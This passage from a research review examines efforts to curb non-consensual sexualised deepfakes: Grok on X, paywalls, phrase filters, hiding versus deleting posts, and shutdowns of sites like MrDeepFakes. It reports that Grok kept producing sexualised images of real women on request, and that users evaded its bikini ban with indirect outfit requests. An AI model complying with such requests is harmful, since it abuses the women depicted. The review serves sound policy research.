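*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* shows that Grok was still producing some sexualised pictures of real people on request in early 2026, although the institute's researchers had the impression that it had stopped. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and Grok had made an image in some 50,000 of them. A model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked each one, confirming 1,526 in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. These cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up more than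 6 percent of the conversations with images.

Abuse of Grok's image generation fell sharply, but the exact size of the fall is unknown because the two studies counted different things. AI Forensics' figure of half of Grok's images covered any picture of a person in minimal clothing, including pictures that people had requested of themselves. The later study's figure of 3 percent covered only cases where the user explicitly asked for a sexualised result and Grok complied.

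The requests that got through were often indirect. About 60 percent were for more revealing clothing and 54 percent were for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit or a maid's costume, while only 5 percent were for swimwear. X's ban had named bikinis. Conger and colleagues had already noticed in January that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Some users had probably switched from bikinis to other garments, a form of displacement within a single tool, though it is hard to be sure without a similar breakdown of the requests in early January.

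Phrase filters work best against people who copy what others type. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit that investigates online abuse, collected an hour of requests on 7 January for its report *Grok'd*. More than half contained similar or repeated phrases that served no purpose except undressing or degrading someone. Blocking those phrases would have stopped many casual users with little effect on anyone else. But two days later, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two ways users were already getting round the safeguards.

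#### Whether payment makes people accountable

CIR saw one advantage in the paywall because subscribers leave billing details. X could use these to identify people who abuse the tool, ban them and make it harder for them to return under a new name. This is the second way friction can work, by making people feel watched. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2026), doubted that payment details would identify many offenders. CIR notes that X accepts cryptocurrency, but thinks even paying that way would put off casual users.

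The evidence from February and March suggests that requiring payment turned most people away, but that X made little use of the billing details of the rest. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4 percent of those who asked Grok for images. A fifth of these users, 170 people, had more than one confirmed case and together accounted for 56 percent of the total. Nine people accounted for 20 percent, an average of more than 30 cases each in a sample that captured only part of Grok's activity. Presumably nearly all of them were paying subscribers whose details X held. Suspending each account after its first few confirmed cases would have prevented a large share of the cases the researchers found.

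A paywall also gives the company a reason to tolerate such customers. AI Forensics describes the January change as making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Paywalls on nudify sites reduce the number of fakes each visitor makes, but they exist to bring in money. Outside pressure on card companies aims at that income.

#### Where Grok's users could go

Neither the paywall nor the ban applied to Grok's own website. CIR found in January that the site required no login and that its age check, where one appeared, was a tick box. AI Forensics found that the overwhelming majority of the content in 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X showed nudity or sexual acts. Grok could still produce sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

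Nobody has measured how many people moved there, or to a nudify site, from X. Moving there took almost no effort, since the same company offered a more permissive version of the same tool. The figures from X therefore cover only public abuse on X and may greatly overstate the fall in the number of fakes people made.

The change could still have spared many women some harm. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of the posts calling on Grok were replies to someone else's post, so the woman in the picture and her followers could see the result straight away, which some requesters clearly wanted. A man who makes a fake on a private website has to decide separately to publish it, under his own account and perhaps in breach of the law. Some will, but others will keep the picture to themselves, so the woman will not find it under her own photo.

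## Hiding posts against deleting them on social platforms

Nudify sites get far fewer visits from social platforms than from search engines, and most of the social traffic comes from YouTube, X and Reddit. But platforms also carry the fakes themselves and posts that advertise the tools. A platform can delete such a post, or leave it up and hide it by dropping it from feeds, folding it behind a button or ranking it so low that few people see it. Platforms seldom tell the author when they hide a post, and users call this silent hiding a shadowban.

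Hiding posts might change what readers do, because people who see less offensive material may produce less of it. It might also change what authors do, because they lose their audience.

### What readers do when a platform hides posts

Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who join under their real names and home addresses, tested hiding offensive content in two randomised trials with 100,000 users each. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish.

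In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid comments that a member had reported as hurtful and that its software predicted moderators would remove. Members in the test group saw threads without these comments unless they clicked a switch to show everything, which they did in under 1 percent of cases. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent, most likely because people had read many of them before anyone reported them.

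In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a Google tool called Perspective scored each post or comment as soon as a member published it, without waiting for reports. The score was an estimate of how likely the text was to be rude enough to make people leave a discussion. If it was 0.7 or more out of 1, Nextdoor kept the post or comment out of the test group's newsfeed and held back notifications about it.

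| | 2022 trial | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States | United States, Canada, Britain, Australia |
| Period compared | 30 days before and after | 60 days before and after |
| Views of offensive comments | −12% | about −70% |
| Views of offensive posts | Filter covered comments only | −95% |
| Visits, reading and posting | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Offensive posts and comments written | No reliable change | No reliable change |

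The only other measure that changed was the average toxicity of the comments people read in the 2023 trial, which fell by 4.8 percent in the test group and 2.6 percent in the control group.

These results should reassure a platform worried about losing visitors, although the second trial could have missed a change in visits of a few percent. They are less informative about whether hiding changes what people write. Offensive posts were very rare on Nextdoor, roughly one in every 1,750 posts that control members viewed in the 2023 trial, so hiding 95 percent of them made little difference to what anyone read. Members also wrote so few offensive comments that the trials could probably have reliably detected only a drop of about half or more.

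A study that hid more content found larger effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, had 742 people install a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube for six weeks. It started without notice and hid 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies on their screens. The participants' own posts and comments became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less toxic on Twitter. They also spent 9 percent less time on Facebook and 22 percent more on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing. This displacement came to less than two minutes a day.

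*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar effect on a platform with Hindi-speaking users, comparing those who got personalised recommendations with those who got random posts. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic content, those who got random posts saw 49 percent less of it and shared 34 percent fewer toxic posts. However, active users who got random posts also spent 35 percent less time on the platform, so they may have shared less of everything.

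Demoting toxic posts doesn't always drive people away. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used five methods to re-rank the feeds of several thousand Americans for six months. One method demoted toxic posts. On average, time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week trial with 2,000 Bluesky users, a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

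Evidence that people write less toxic posts when they see fewer toxic ones is relevant to synthetic intimate imagery, because repeated phrases in requests to Grok suggest that the people who make it copy one another. Hiding fakes and requests for them early could therefore prevent some abuse, even if the people who posted them never notice that their posts were hidden.

### What authors do

The Nextdoor trials cannot show how authors react to losing an audience, because Nextdoor randomised readers, not authors. The test group did not see rude comments and the control group did, whichever group the author was in, so authors in both groups lost the same readers.

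Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied commenters directly, using 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta. Facebook's software scored how likely each comment was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers chose to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter. It also barred commenters with a recent violation from posting for a day.

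A comment that scores just above a threshold is much like one that scores just below it. If their authors then behave differently, Facebook's action is probably the cause. The cut-off is not clean, though, because users can report a low-scoring comment and other systems sometimes spare a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided one jump at the threshold by another:

> effect of deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted

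Suppose the share of comments Facebook deletes jumps from 10 to 60 percent at the threshold, and authors just above it have 0.05 fewer later violations on average. The effect of deletion is then 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations per author.

The table shows the estimates for authors without a recent violation. Later violations are comments that Facebook went on to hide or delete.

| Change per author | Deletion with a warning | Hiding |
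|---|---|---|
| Later violations, 7 days | −0.117 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Later violations, 28 days | −0.192 | +0.032 (not significant) |
| Posts and comments, 7 days | −4.55 | −0.57 (not significant) |
| Posts and comments, 28 days | −1.99 (not significant) | −0.35 (not significant) |

Authors just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 later violations in the first week, so deletion roughly halved the number. Within a month, authors whose comments had been deleted were commenting about as much as before, but they still broke the rule less often.

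The first-week estimate for hiding covers more than 700,000 authors, and its margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.01 violations, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. But the estimate applies only to comments near the lower threshold, which were milder, and hiding worse comments might have had more effect. The estimate for deletion is more directly useful. Facebook normally hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, so the estimate shows what deletion adds to hiding.

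### Whether the warning makes the difference

Facebook warns users when it deletes their comments but not when it hides them. Grüning and Katsaros think this is the simplest explanation for the difference, and it makes sense that people don't respond to a measure they don't know about.

The Facebook data only partly fit this explanation. The one-day suspension can't be the main cause, because first-time offenders changed their behaviour without one. But Facebook always combined deletion with a warning, so the data cannot separate their effects. The warning may also work mainly as a threat, since another violation can lead to a suspension.

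Other people in the thread also broke the rules less often, although Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion prevented about 0.9 later violations, while similar threads without a deletion averaged about 1.5. Most of the effect remained when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the warned author's comments. The warning may still have helped indirectly, if that person stopped provoking the others.

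Telling people that their posts had been demoted did not seem to be enough under an older Facebook policy. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent and colleagues (2022) examined how Facebook demoted groups and websites that repeatedly shared misinformation between 2019 and 2021. They report that a group or website could have its posts demoted if it shared two items rated false by fact-checkers within 90 days. In 138 groups that met this condition, engagement (likes, shares and comments) fell by a median of 31 percent per post. It fell by 16 percent in groups whose administrators had complained publicly about a demotion notice. Engagement with articles from repeat-offender websites fell by 41 to 47 percent.

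The groups that had received a notice barely changed. They published a median of 14.4 posts a day in the month before it and 11.9 in the month after, a fall that could be due to chance. The median share of their links that went to low-credibility sites was 10 percent in both months. According to the notice, administrators could help restore the group's distribution by deleting the false post, so a group could recover its reach without changing its habits. These groups had also complained in public, and may have been more defiant than others.

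Total engagement did not fall in the long run either. Engagement in the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with posts linking to the websites fell after mid-2020, but it fell in the same way on Twitter, which did not have Facebook's fact-checking partnerships. The news site Rappler reported that Emmanuel Vincent, who directs the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, told a conference that people who share misinformation by mistake sometimes correct it. He said the groups and pages that spread it on a large scale "really know what they are doing".

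Deleting posts can also fail to reduce total engagement. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) examines Facebook's removal of anti-vaccine content during the pandemic. The number of posts in anti-vaccine groups fell by 63 percent, but engagement with those groups rose 52 percent above what earlier trends predicted. Anti-vaccine pages, where only the owner publishes, lost 51 percent of their posts and 37 percent of their engagement. Engagement may not have fallen in groups because any member could post a replacement.

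More recent research also suggests that learning of a sanction does not by itself change people's behavior. On X, users can attach a public correction, called a community note, to a misleading post, which stays up. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found practically no change in how much users posted in the four weeks after their first correction.

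One experiment on Twitter provides only weak evidence that deletion fails to deter hateful posting. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, collected 6,000 tweets that contained slurs, mostly about disability, or denied the Holocaust, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Twitter became more likely to remove the reported tweets, but the users who had posted them went on posting as much as before and were no less hateful. Because reporting increased removals by only 1.4 percentage points, average behavior would hardly have changed even if deletion had strongly affected the few additional users who experienced it.

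The same experiment suggests that sanctions can help the people under attack even when the attackers don't change their behavior. Users who had received the reported tweets as replies spent 10 percent more time on Twitter over the next three weeks. Some of this effect probably came from sanctions that outsiders could not see, such as temporary account locks.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, provide the clearest evidence on how people react to notices about serious violations. They followed Reddit users after 11.8 million removal notices from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each user was to cut back sharply on posting, keep breaking rules or carry on within the rules. After notices about harmful or illegal content, the average probability of cutting back sharply was 14.5 percent, compared with 8.1 percent after notices about formatting. The probability of carrying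 on within the rules was 76.5 percent, compared with 87.8 percent. Long messages about harmful content were also associated with more rule-breaking afterwards. The study has no comparison group of users whose posts Reddit's moderators removed without a notice, so it can't show how much of this behaviour the notices caused.

When someone posts fake nudes of a colleague, getting him to post fewer is a good outcome. If he wants to keep his account, he probably resembles Facebook's first-time offenders more than the misinformation groups, so the evidence favours deleting his posts with a warning over hiding them silently. EU law requires large platforms to notify users when their posts are demoted as well as when they are deleted. Deletion also protects the woman in the picture better, because people who know about a hidden image can still find it and share it.

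### Posts that promote nudify tools

People who promote nudify tools want clicks and are unlikely to care whether a platform disapproves. The network that Patane traced on X spread its 74,000 posts over about 45,000 accounts, fewer than two each on average. The posts followed 16 templates, each of which began with amazement at a new AI tool, claimed that it could undress people in photos, and ended with a link and three hashtags.

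The ten busiest accounts in one week of February typically had fewer than ten followers, no biography and an automatically generated name. The operator loses almost nothing when such an account is suspended, and probably nobody would read a warning sent to it.

A promoter who works for commission earns money according to a simple formula:

> earnings per post = views × click rate × share of visitors who pay × commission

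If 1,000 people see a post, 1 percent of them click, 2 percent of those subscribe and the affiliate earns $8 per subscription, the post earns $1.60. A warning changes none of these numbers, whereas hiding and deletion both reduce views. A filter that removes 95 percent of views, as Nextdoor's did in 2023, would cut the earnings to 8 cents, while one that removes 12 percent, as the 2022 version did, would leave $1.41.

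How fast X acts may therefore matter more than whether it hides or deletes a post. If X deletes a post after a week, most of the people who would ever see it probably already have. A filter that hides the post within seconds would prevent more views.

Eight cents may still be worth earning because an automated post costs almost nothing, so the promoter might keep posting, or post 20 times as often to recover the lost income. The number of posts is a poor measure of whether hiding works against promoters, because it could stay the same or rise while visits fall sharply. Some of the extra posts might get past the filter. With only 16 templates in use, X could catch most copies by matching text, at least until the operator rewrote the templates.

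One advantage of silently hiding posts over suspending accounts is that the operator may keep using accounts nobody sees instead of replacing them. This probably wouldn't last long, because affiliate links record clicks and the operator would notice when the clicks stopped. X may already be hiding some of these posts, which would explain their low engagement, though accounts without followers would get little anyway.

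The network is probably not the main source of visits from X. At its average rate, it would have posted about 20,000 times during the three months in which X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten largest nudify sites. To account for all those visits, each post would have needed to bring in more than 60 visitors, which is unlikely for accounts with hardly any followers.

The promoted service's own X account had about 90,000 followers, though some may belong to the network, since half of the network's ten busiest accounts followed it and reposted its content. Deleting the account would take away an audience that the operator could not quickly rebuild. If X only hid its posts from feeds, followers could still open the profile and find the link.

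X could also block links to nudify sites, which would work against throwaway accounts, prominent accounts and Grok's recommendations. Its rules already prohibit links to harmful sites, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that users could still reach all ten of the largest nudify sites from X. X would have to keep adding the operators' new domains to its blocklist.

None of these studies measured visits to an outside harm service. They counted views, engagement, comments and violations, mostly on the platforms themselves. Someone who no longer sees a promotion on X may find the same tool through a search engine, and a platform could not detect this by counting clicks on its own links. A browser extension like the one Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used could detect it by hiding the promotions from half of the participants and recording everyone's visits to nudify sites. Very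 few of 742 participants would visit such a site, though, so the experiment would need a far larger group.

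## Shutting down whole sites and communities

Shutting down a site cuts off everyone who visits it, including customers who had bookmarked it and could still reach it if it were only removed from search results. But its users are still around, and usually its operators are too, so how much harm a shutdown prevents depends on what both groups do next. The closure with the most evidence is that of MrDeepFakes, a deepfake hosting site that went offline in May 2025 and had grown out of an earlier shutdown.

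### How a ban on Reddit led to MrDeepFakes

The first large deepfake community was r/deepfakes on Reddit, where people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos and helped each other with the software. It had over 90,000 subscribers, according to Ding and colleagues. Reddit banned it in February 2018, about two months after it became active, and Twitter and Discord removed similar groups around the same time. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban.

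*Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared activity before and after the move from the subreddit to the MrDeepFakes forum. The forum averaged 724.5 posts a month between January 2020 and August 2021, about 9.5 percent of the subreddit's peak in January 2018, which implies a peak of around 7,600 posts. The forum's busiest month in that period had 953 posts.

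Some of that fall would probably have happened without a ban. The press had discovered r/deepfakes only weeks before its peak, and many people who came to look would have lost interest. Timmerman and colleagues also counted only activity on the forum, not the videos on the main site.

The video library on MrDeepFakes grew from 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes also rose. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public pages for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* and found that by November 2023 the library held 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people. 1,880 users had uploaded the videos, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. By July 2024 MrDeepFakes was among the 10,000 most popular websites in the world.

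The forum does not seem to have grown in the same way. It had roughly 26,000 posts by August 2021 and 43,350 by November 2023, an increase of about 650 a month. The comparison is rough because the two teams collected their data differently, but it suggests that deepfake makers never regained a meeting place as busy as the one Reddit closed, while the audience for their work became very large.

Timmerman and colleagues call one side effect of the ban a cautionary tale. Reddit had removed the technical help along with the pornography, so people who wanted advice on face-swapping software for any purpose had few places to go except a pornography site, MrDeepFakes. The web page for the most popular program linked to MrDeepFakes eight times, and 17 of the 30 YouTube tutorials the researchers sampled linked to that page or to the page for a sister program. Members who had watched one group after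 another close came to see MrDeepFakes as the only safe place left.

### Why MrDeepFakes closed

On 4 May 2025 a shutdown notice replaced the site. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the notice, which said that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently, that data loss had made it impossible to continue, and that the site would not relaunch.

Nobody outside seems to know which provider it was or why it acted, as 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* pointed out at the time. On 28 April, within days of the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on request. The investigative group Bellingcat (2025), working with Danish and Canadian news organisations, was also about to identify a Canadian pharmacist as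 a major figure behind the site. The site closed soon after the reporters asked him for comment, and Bellingcat thinks the two events were related.

All three explanations could be true at once. A provider might have dropped the site because of the vote, or because journalists were asking questions. Losing a provider doesn't normally close a website for good, since the operator can look for another, but this operator gave up. Lost data or the fear of being named would explain that, although the notice is the only evidence that data was lost.

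Some of the people running the site may also have been ready to stop. In February 2024 a staff member wrote on the forum that if the United States banned deepfakes, he could do something else with his life without feeling bad about quitting. Han and colleagues cite this as a sign that laws can influence even committed members. The site's search traffic had also fallen after Google's demotion in spring 2024, and that August GitHub, which hosts software projects, disabled the page of the program its members relied on most.

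Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told CBS News that users of Mr. Deepfakes would scatter to places such as Telegram, and that no replacement would be as big or prominent (*AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support*). His prediction about where users would go is easier to test than his prediction about the size and prominence of any replacement.

### Three other sites after the closure

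In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (February 2026), Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University examined three sites that already carried synthetic intimate imagery. They name only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes of well-known adults. Website B is an image site where users categorize their uploads, and one category is for AI-generated pictures. On 4chan, the researchers chose a board where people ask others to find or make sexual images. They read 1,000 randomly selected opening posts and judged that 86.1 percent asked for synthetic intimate imagery. Most seemed to be about private individuals, often the requester's girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

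The researchers counted new posts in each section every week from November 2024 through September 2025. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months. They treated the House vote and the closure a week later as a single event, beginning on 28 April.

Like the economists who studied the pharmacy ads, they compared each section with a synthetic control, here a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. The estimated effect is the average weekly gap between the two over the 23 weeks after 28 April.

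To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure for each ordinary section and calculated the same ratio every time:

> ratio = average squared gap after 28 April ÷ average squared gap before

A section has a high ratio if it followed its synthetic control closely until April and then diverged from it. On Website A, the fakes section had the highest ratio of the 27 sections, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 27 (3.7 percent).

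| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week | Rank of the ratio for posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | +737 | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | No reliable estimate | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | No reliable estimate | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | Users are anonymous | 1st of 10 |

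The sections differ greatly in size, so the raw numbers are hard to compare. As a share of each section's average week over the whole period, the gap is roughly half on Website A, a third on 4chan and a ninth in Website B's AI category. None of the five sections had a statistically significant fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity to other places instead of suppressing it.

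### How much of the rise came from MrDeepFakes

Website A began to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Former MrDeepFakes users can't have caused this, because MrDeepFakes was still running. The researchers suggest that people may have anticipated the law, or that the 16 March deadline for sites covered by Britain's Online Safety Act to assess the risk of illegal content may have played a part.

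They moved the start date back to 16 March and re-estimated the effect. The average gap was nearly the same, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio rose from 79 to 635. So the break on Website A is real, and it fits a March start much better than an April one. The closure may have added to an increase already under way, but this design can't separate the two.

The 4chan result has a different weakness. An incident took the whole site offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote. The synthetic control should partly correct for this because the comparison boards were down too. But people who wanted a picture made probably still wanted it after the outage, so requests could have piled up in a way that ordinary posts did not. A backlog might explain a few busy weeks in May, but hardly five months of higher activity. There were also so few usable comparison boards that the strongest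 possible result was ranking first out of ten, so even a huge effect could not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

On Website B, people may have changed how they labelled their pictures more than what they posted. The AI-generated category gained 103 posts a week while the celebrity category lost 65, although the drop could be due to chance. Someone worried about a new law might well stop labelling a fake as a picture of a celebrity, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they can't rule this out. The timing is also odd if the new posts came from people who had lost their usual site, since posts in the AI category dipped slightly until mid-June and only then climbed.

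Another problem with all of the comparisons is that their synthetic controls consist of pornography sections with little AI material. If image generators became better or easier to use in spring 2025, AI sections would have grown faster than the others whether or not MrDeepFakes had closed.

A rough comparison suggests that people who had uploaded videos to MrDeepFakes cannot account for all of Website A's growth. Up to November 2023, MrDeepFakes received on average about 145 new videos and 145 forum posts a week. It was presumably busier by 2025, perhaps much busier, but Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. Website A also gained 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or over 2,500 in total, although this includes people who returned after two months of silence. Only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes when Han and colleagues collected their data. Either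 many people who used to watch or chat on MrDeepFakes began to post pictures elsewhere, or much of Website A's growth had nothing to do with MrDeepFakes.

The 4chan requests are an especially poor match for MrDeepFakes. People on the 4chan board mostly wanted fakes of women they knew, while MrDeepFakes users mostly wanted famous women. The site officially accepted only celebrities, although Han and colleagues found that 14 percent of the people they looked into fell well short of its definition of a celebrity.

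Posts also leave out most of the people involved. MrDeepFakes had about 800,000 views for every uploader. Its videos averaged some 5 million views a week over the site's life to November 2023, and probably many more by the end. For total viewing to have stayed level after the closure, other sites would have needed to gain at least that many. Nobody has measured whether they did, and none of the three synthetic controls includes the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes itself:

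> change in total use = gain on other sites − loss at the closed site

The study estimates part of the first term but not the second. It is decent evidence that some activity moved, and good evidence that neither the vote nor the closure scared people away from the three sites. It can't show that as many people watched or made deepfakes as before, and Ajder's guess that no successor would be as prominent could still be right.

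Counts of other services don't settle the matter either. Indicator, which lists the closure among the year's few successes, found only slight growth in visits to the top nudify sites in the six months to October 2025. That period began just before MrDeepFakes went offline, so its users don't seem to have moved to nudify sites in large numbers. Dedicated hosting sites survived, however. Researchers who checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 found 88 that hosted AI-made intimate images without consent and 38 devoted to them, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). There is no matching count from before the closure.

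### Shutdowns of other kinds of site

Researchers have measured more after some other shutdowns, including a few where they could count the harmful act as well as the traffic.

#### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass individuals, many of them transgender. After a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped serving it in September 2022, and several other companies cut it off over the following months. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2024) tracked the forum through this effort, which they consider probably the most extensive of its kind by industry.

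The forum was online only intermittently for several weeks. Some members moved to Telegram, and visitors shifted to web addresses the forum had stopped using. Then the campaigners lost interest, the main address came back and users quickly returned. Posts, active users and visits settled at about half their previous levels.

Losing half is substantial for a measure that failed to close the site. But about 87 percent of casual users left, compared with around half of the core members, who are presumably responsible for most of the harassment. The publicity also brought in newcomers, who became more toxic during their first weeks there. Vu and colleagues did not measure how much harassment the targets experienced, so harm may have fallen by much less than half.

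#### DDoS-for-hire sites

Police have shut down DDoS-for-hire services in several rounds. These services are the closest parallel to nudify sites in this group because they are cheap, need no skill, and compete with dozens of similar sites. Researchers can detect the attacks, whereas nudify tools leave no such trace.

Collier and colleagues, who studied the police advertisements discussed earlier, also examined shutdowns. When the police closed a single service, attacks fell only briefly. When Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where these services advertised, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined seizures with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

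In a larger international operation that began in December 2022, police seized sites in two waves. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) evaluated the operation in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Seized services that came back | About half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40% | Hardly any |

The services that returned used new web addresses similar to the old ones, but they received 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. That drop alone was a misleading measure of the operation's success, because the overall effect on attacks lasted six weeks at most. Most customers had evidently found another service instead of looking for the old one.

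This is the strongest evidence against judging a shutdown by visits to the closed site. In the earlier model of monthly users, shutting one site beat de-indexing in the long run only if fewer than about 68 percent of would-be new users found a substitute. For DDoS-for-hire, that share seems to have been close to 100 percent within two months.

#### Sex advertising in the United States

In 2018 Congress passed two related bills against online sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA. Within two weeks, two large sites stopped carrying advertisements for commercial sex. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary of Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), the law and the closures had no apparent effect on arrests for prostitution or on violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased significantly at foreign sites outside the reach of American law.

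Arrests are an imperfect measure of prostitution because they also depend on how hard the police look, and the police may have found it harder to investigate once the advertisements were abroad. Still, advertisers and customers had a strong reason to find each other again, and a foreign site only had to let them. The same is true of people who sell and buy custom deepfakes.

#### Reddit's bans

Reddit's bans look more successful, at least on Reddit. In 2015 it banned several abusive communities, including one that mocked fat people and one for racists. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), an earlier study by Chandrasekharan and others, found that more members of the banned communities than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent, and the communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

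Results were weaker after the 2020 mass ban. Most of the affected users stayed, and on average they became only slightly less toxic. One reason may be that the 2015 study counted particular hateful words from the banned communities' own jargon, whereas toxicity scores cover all kinds of rudeness.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities banned from Reddit as they moved to their own websites: r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined before banning it, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the former members of r/The_Donald became more toxic on their new site.

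The move from r/deepfakes to MrDeepFakes fits this pattern, as the new site was much quieter than the old community for a long time. None of these communities had a ready-made substitute, so members had to build one and then persuade others to join, without Reddit's front page to bring in casual visitors.

### What made the losses last

How quickly each site or community recovered depended a good deal on what its operators and members had left after the shutdown.

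| Shutdown | What was left | First return | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/deepfakes, 2018 | Software and members' own files | New site after 8 days | About 90% of monthly posts, still in August 2021 |
| Sex advertising sites, 2018 | Advertisers, customers, foreign sites | Within months, elsewhere | None found in arrests or violence |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Owner, archive, spare web addresses | Several weeks of outages | About half of activity |
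| DDoS-for-hire, first wave, 2022 | Operators, software, rival services | Median of 1 day for half of them | 20–40% of attacks, for up to 6 weeks |
| MrDeepFakes, 2025 | Unclear, since the site reported data loss | None announced | Unknown |

#### Effort needed to rebuild

MrDeepFakes took years to build. Besides its videos, it had a forum where 80.6 percent of question threads got a reply, half of them within about three and a half hours. The older methods required 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the victim's face to make a convincing video, and members shared ready-made collections for free. If the operator really lost the data, a successor would have to start from almost nothing, and newcomers would have nobody to ask for help.

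Some of the forum's material survived, though. Han and colleagues found that 81.6 percent of the threads sharing collections of faces linked to outside file-sharing sites, so the files could have stayed online even if the forum's list of links was lost. Members also kept their own copies. Similarly, the models that Civitai banned could move to Hugging Face because each model is a file that anyone can upload again. Hugging Face also prohibits sexual material of real people made without consent, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that enforcement there depends on reports and on moderation at scale.

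A nudify service is much easier to rebuild than a video library. It needs a web page, a payment method and access to an image generator, which other operators sell. It has no archive to lose, and its customers don't talk to each other. Closing one is therefore probably more like seizing a DDoS-for-hire site than closing MrDeepFakes. The seized DDoS-for-hire sites that returned took a day or two to come back.

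For the same reason, making each image harder to produce may do more to deter deepfake makers than closing their meeting places. In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfake models on Colab, its service for borrowing powerful computers, which many members of MrDeepFakes had used for free. Some of them soon found ways round the ban, but two years later others were still reporting errors. It seems to Han and colleagues that such changes make the abuse harder and more expensive without ending it, perhaps by enough to turn away people with less money or skill. However, these changes are becoming less effective as tools that need only one photo improve.

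#### Arrests

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson doubt that court orders against one service provider after another can suppress a scattered community unless the authorities also stop the people who maintain it, by arrest or otherwise. The owner of Kiwi Farms spent the weeks of outages finding new providers, which supports their view. The FBI's 2018 operation also supports it, because it included arrests and its effects lasted longer than those of seizing single services. But the operation also closed many services at once, so it's unclear how much the arrests contributed.

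MrDeepFakes may belong here as well. Nobody had arrested its operators when it closed, but reporters had found a man they believed to be one of them. It is plausible but unproven that he stopped because of that. If he did, the reporters achieved more than the provider's decision could have on its own.

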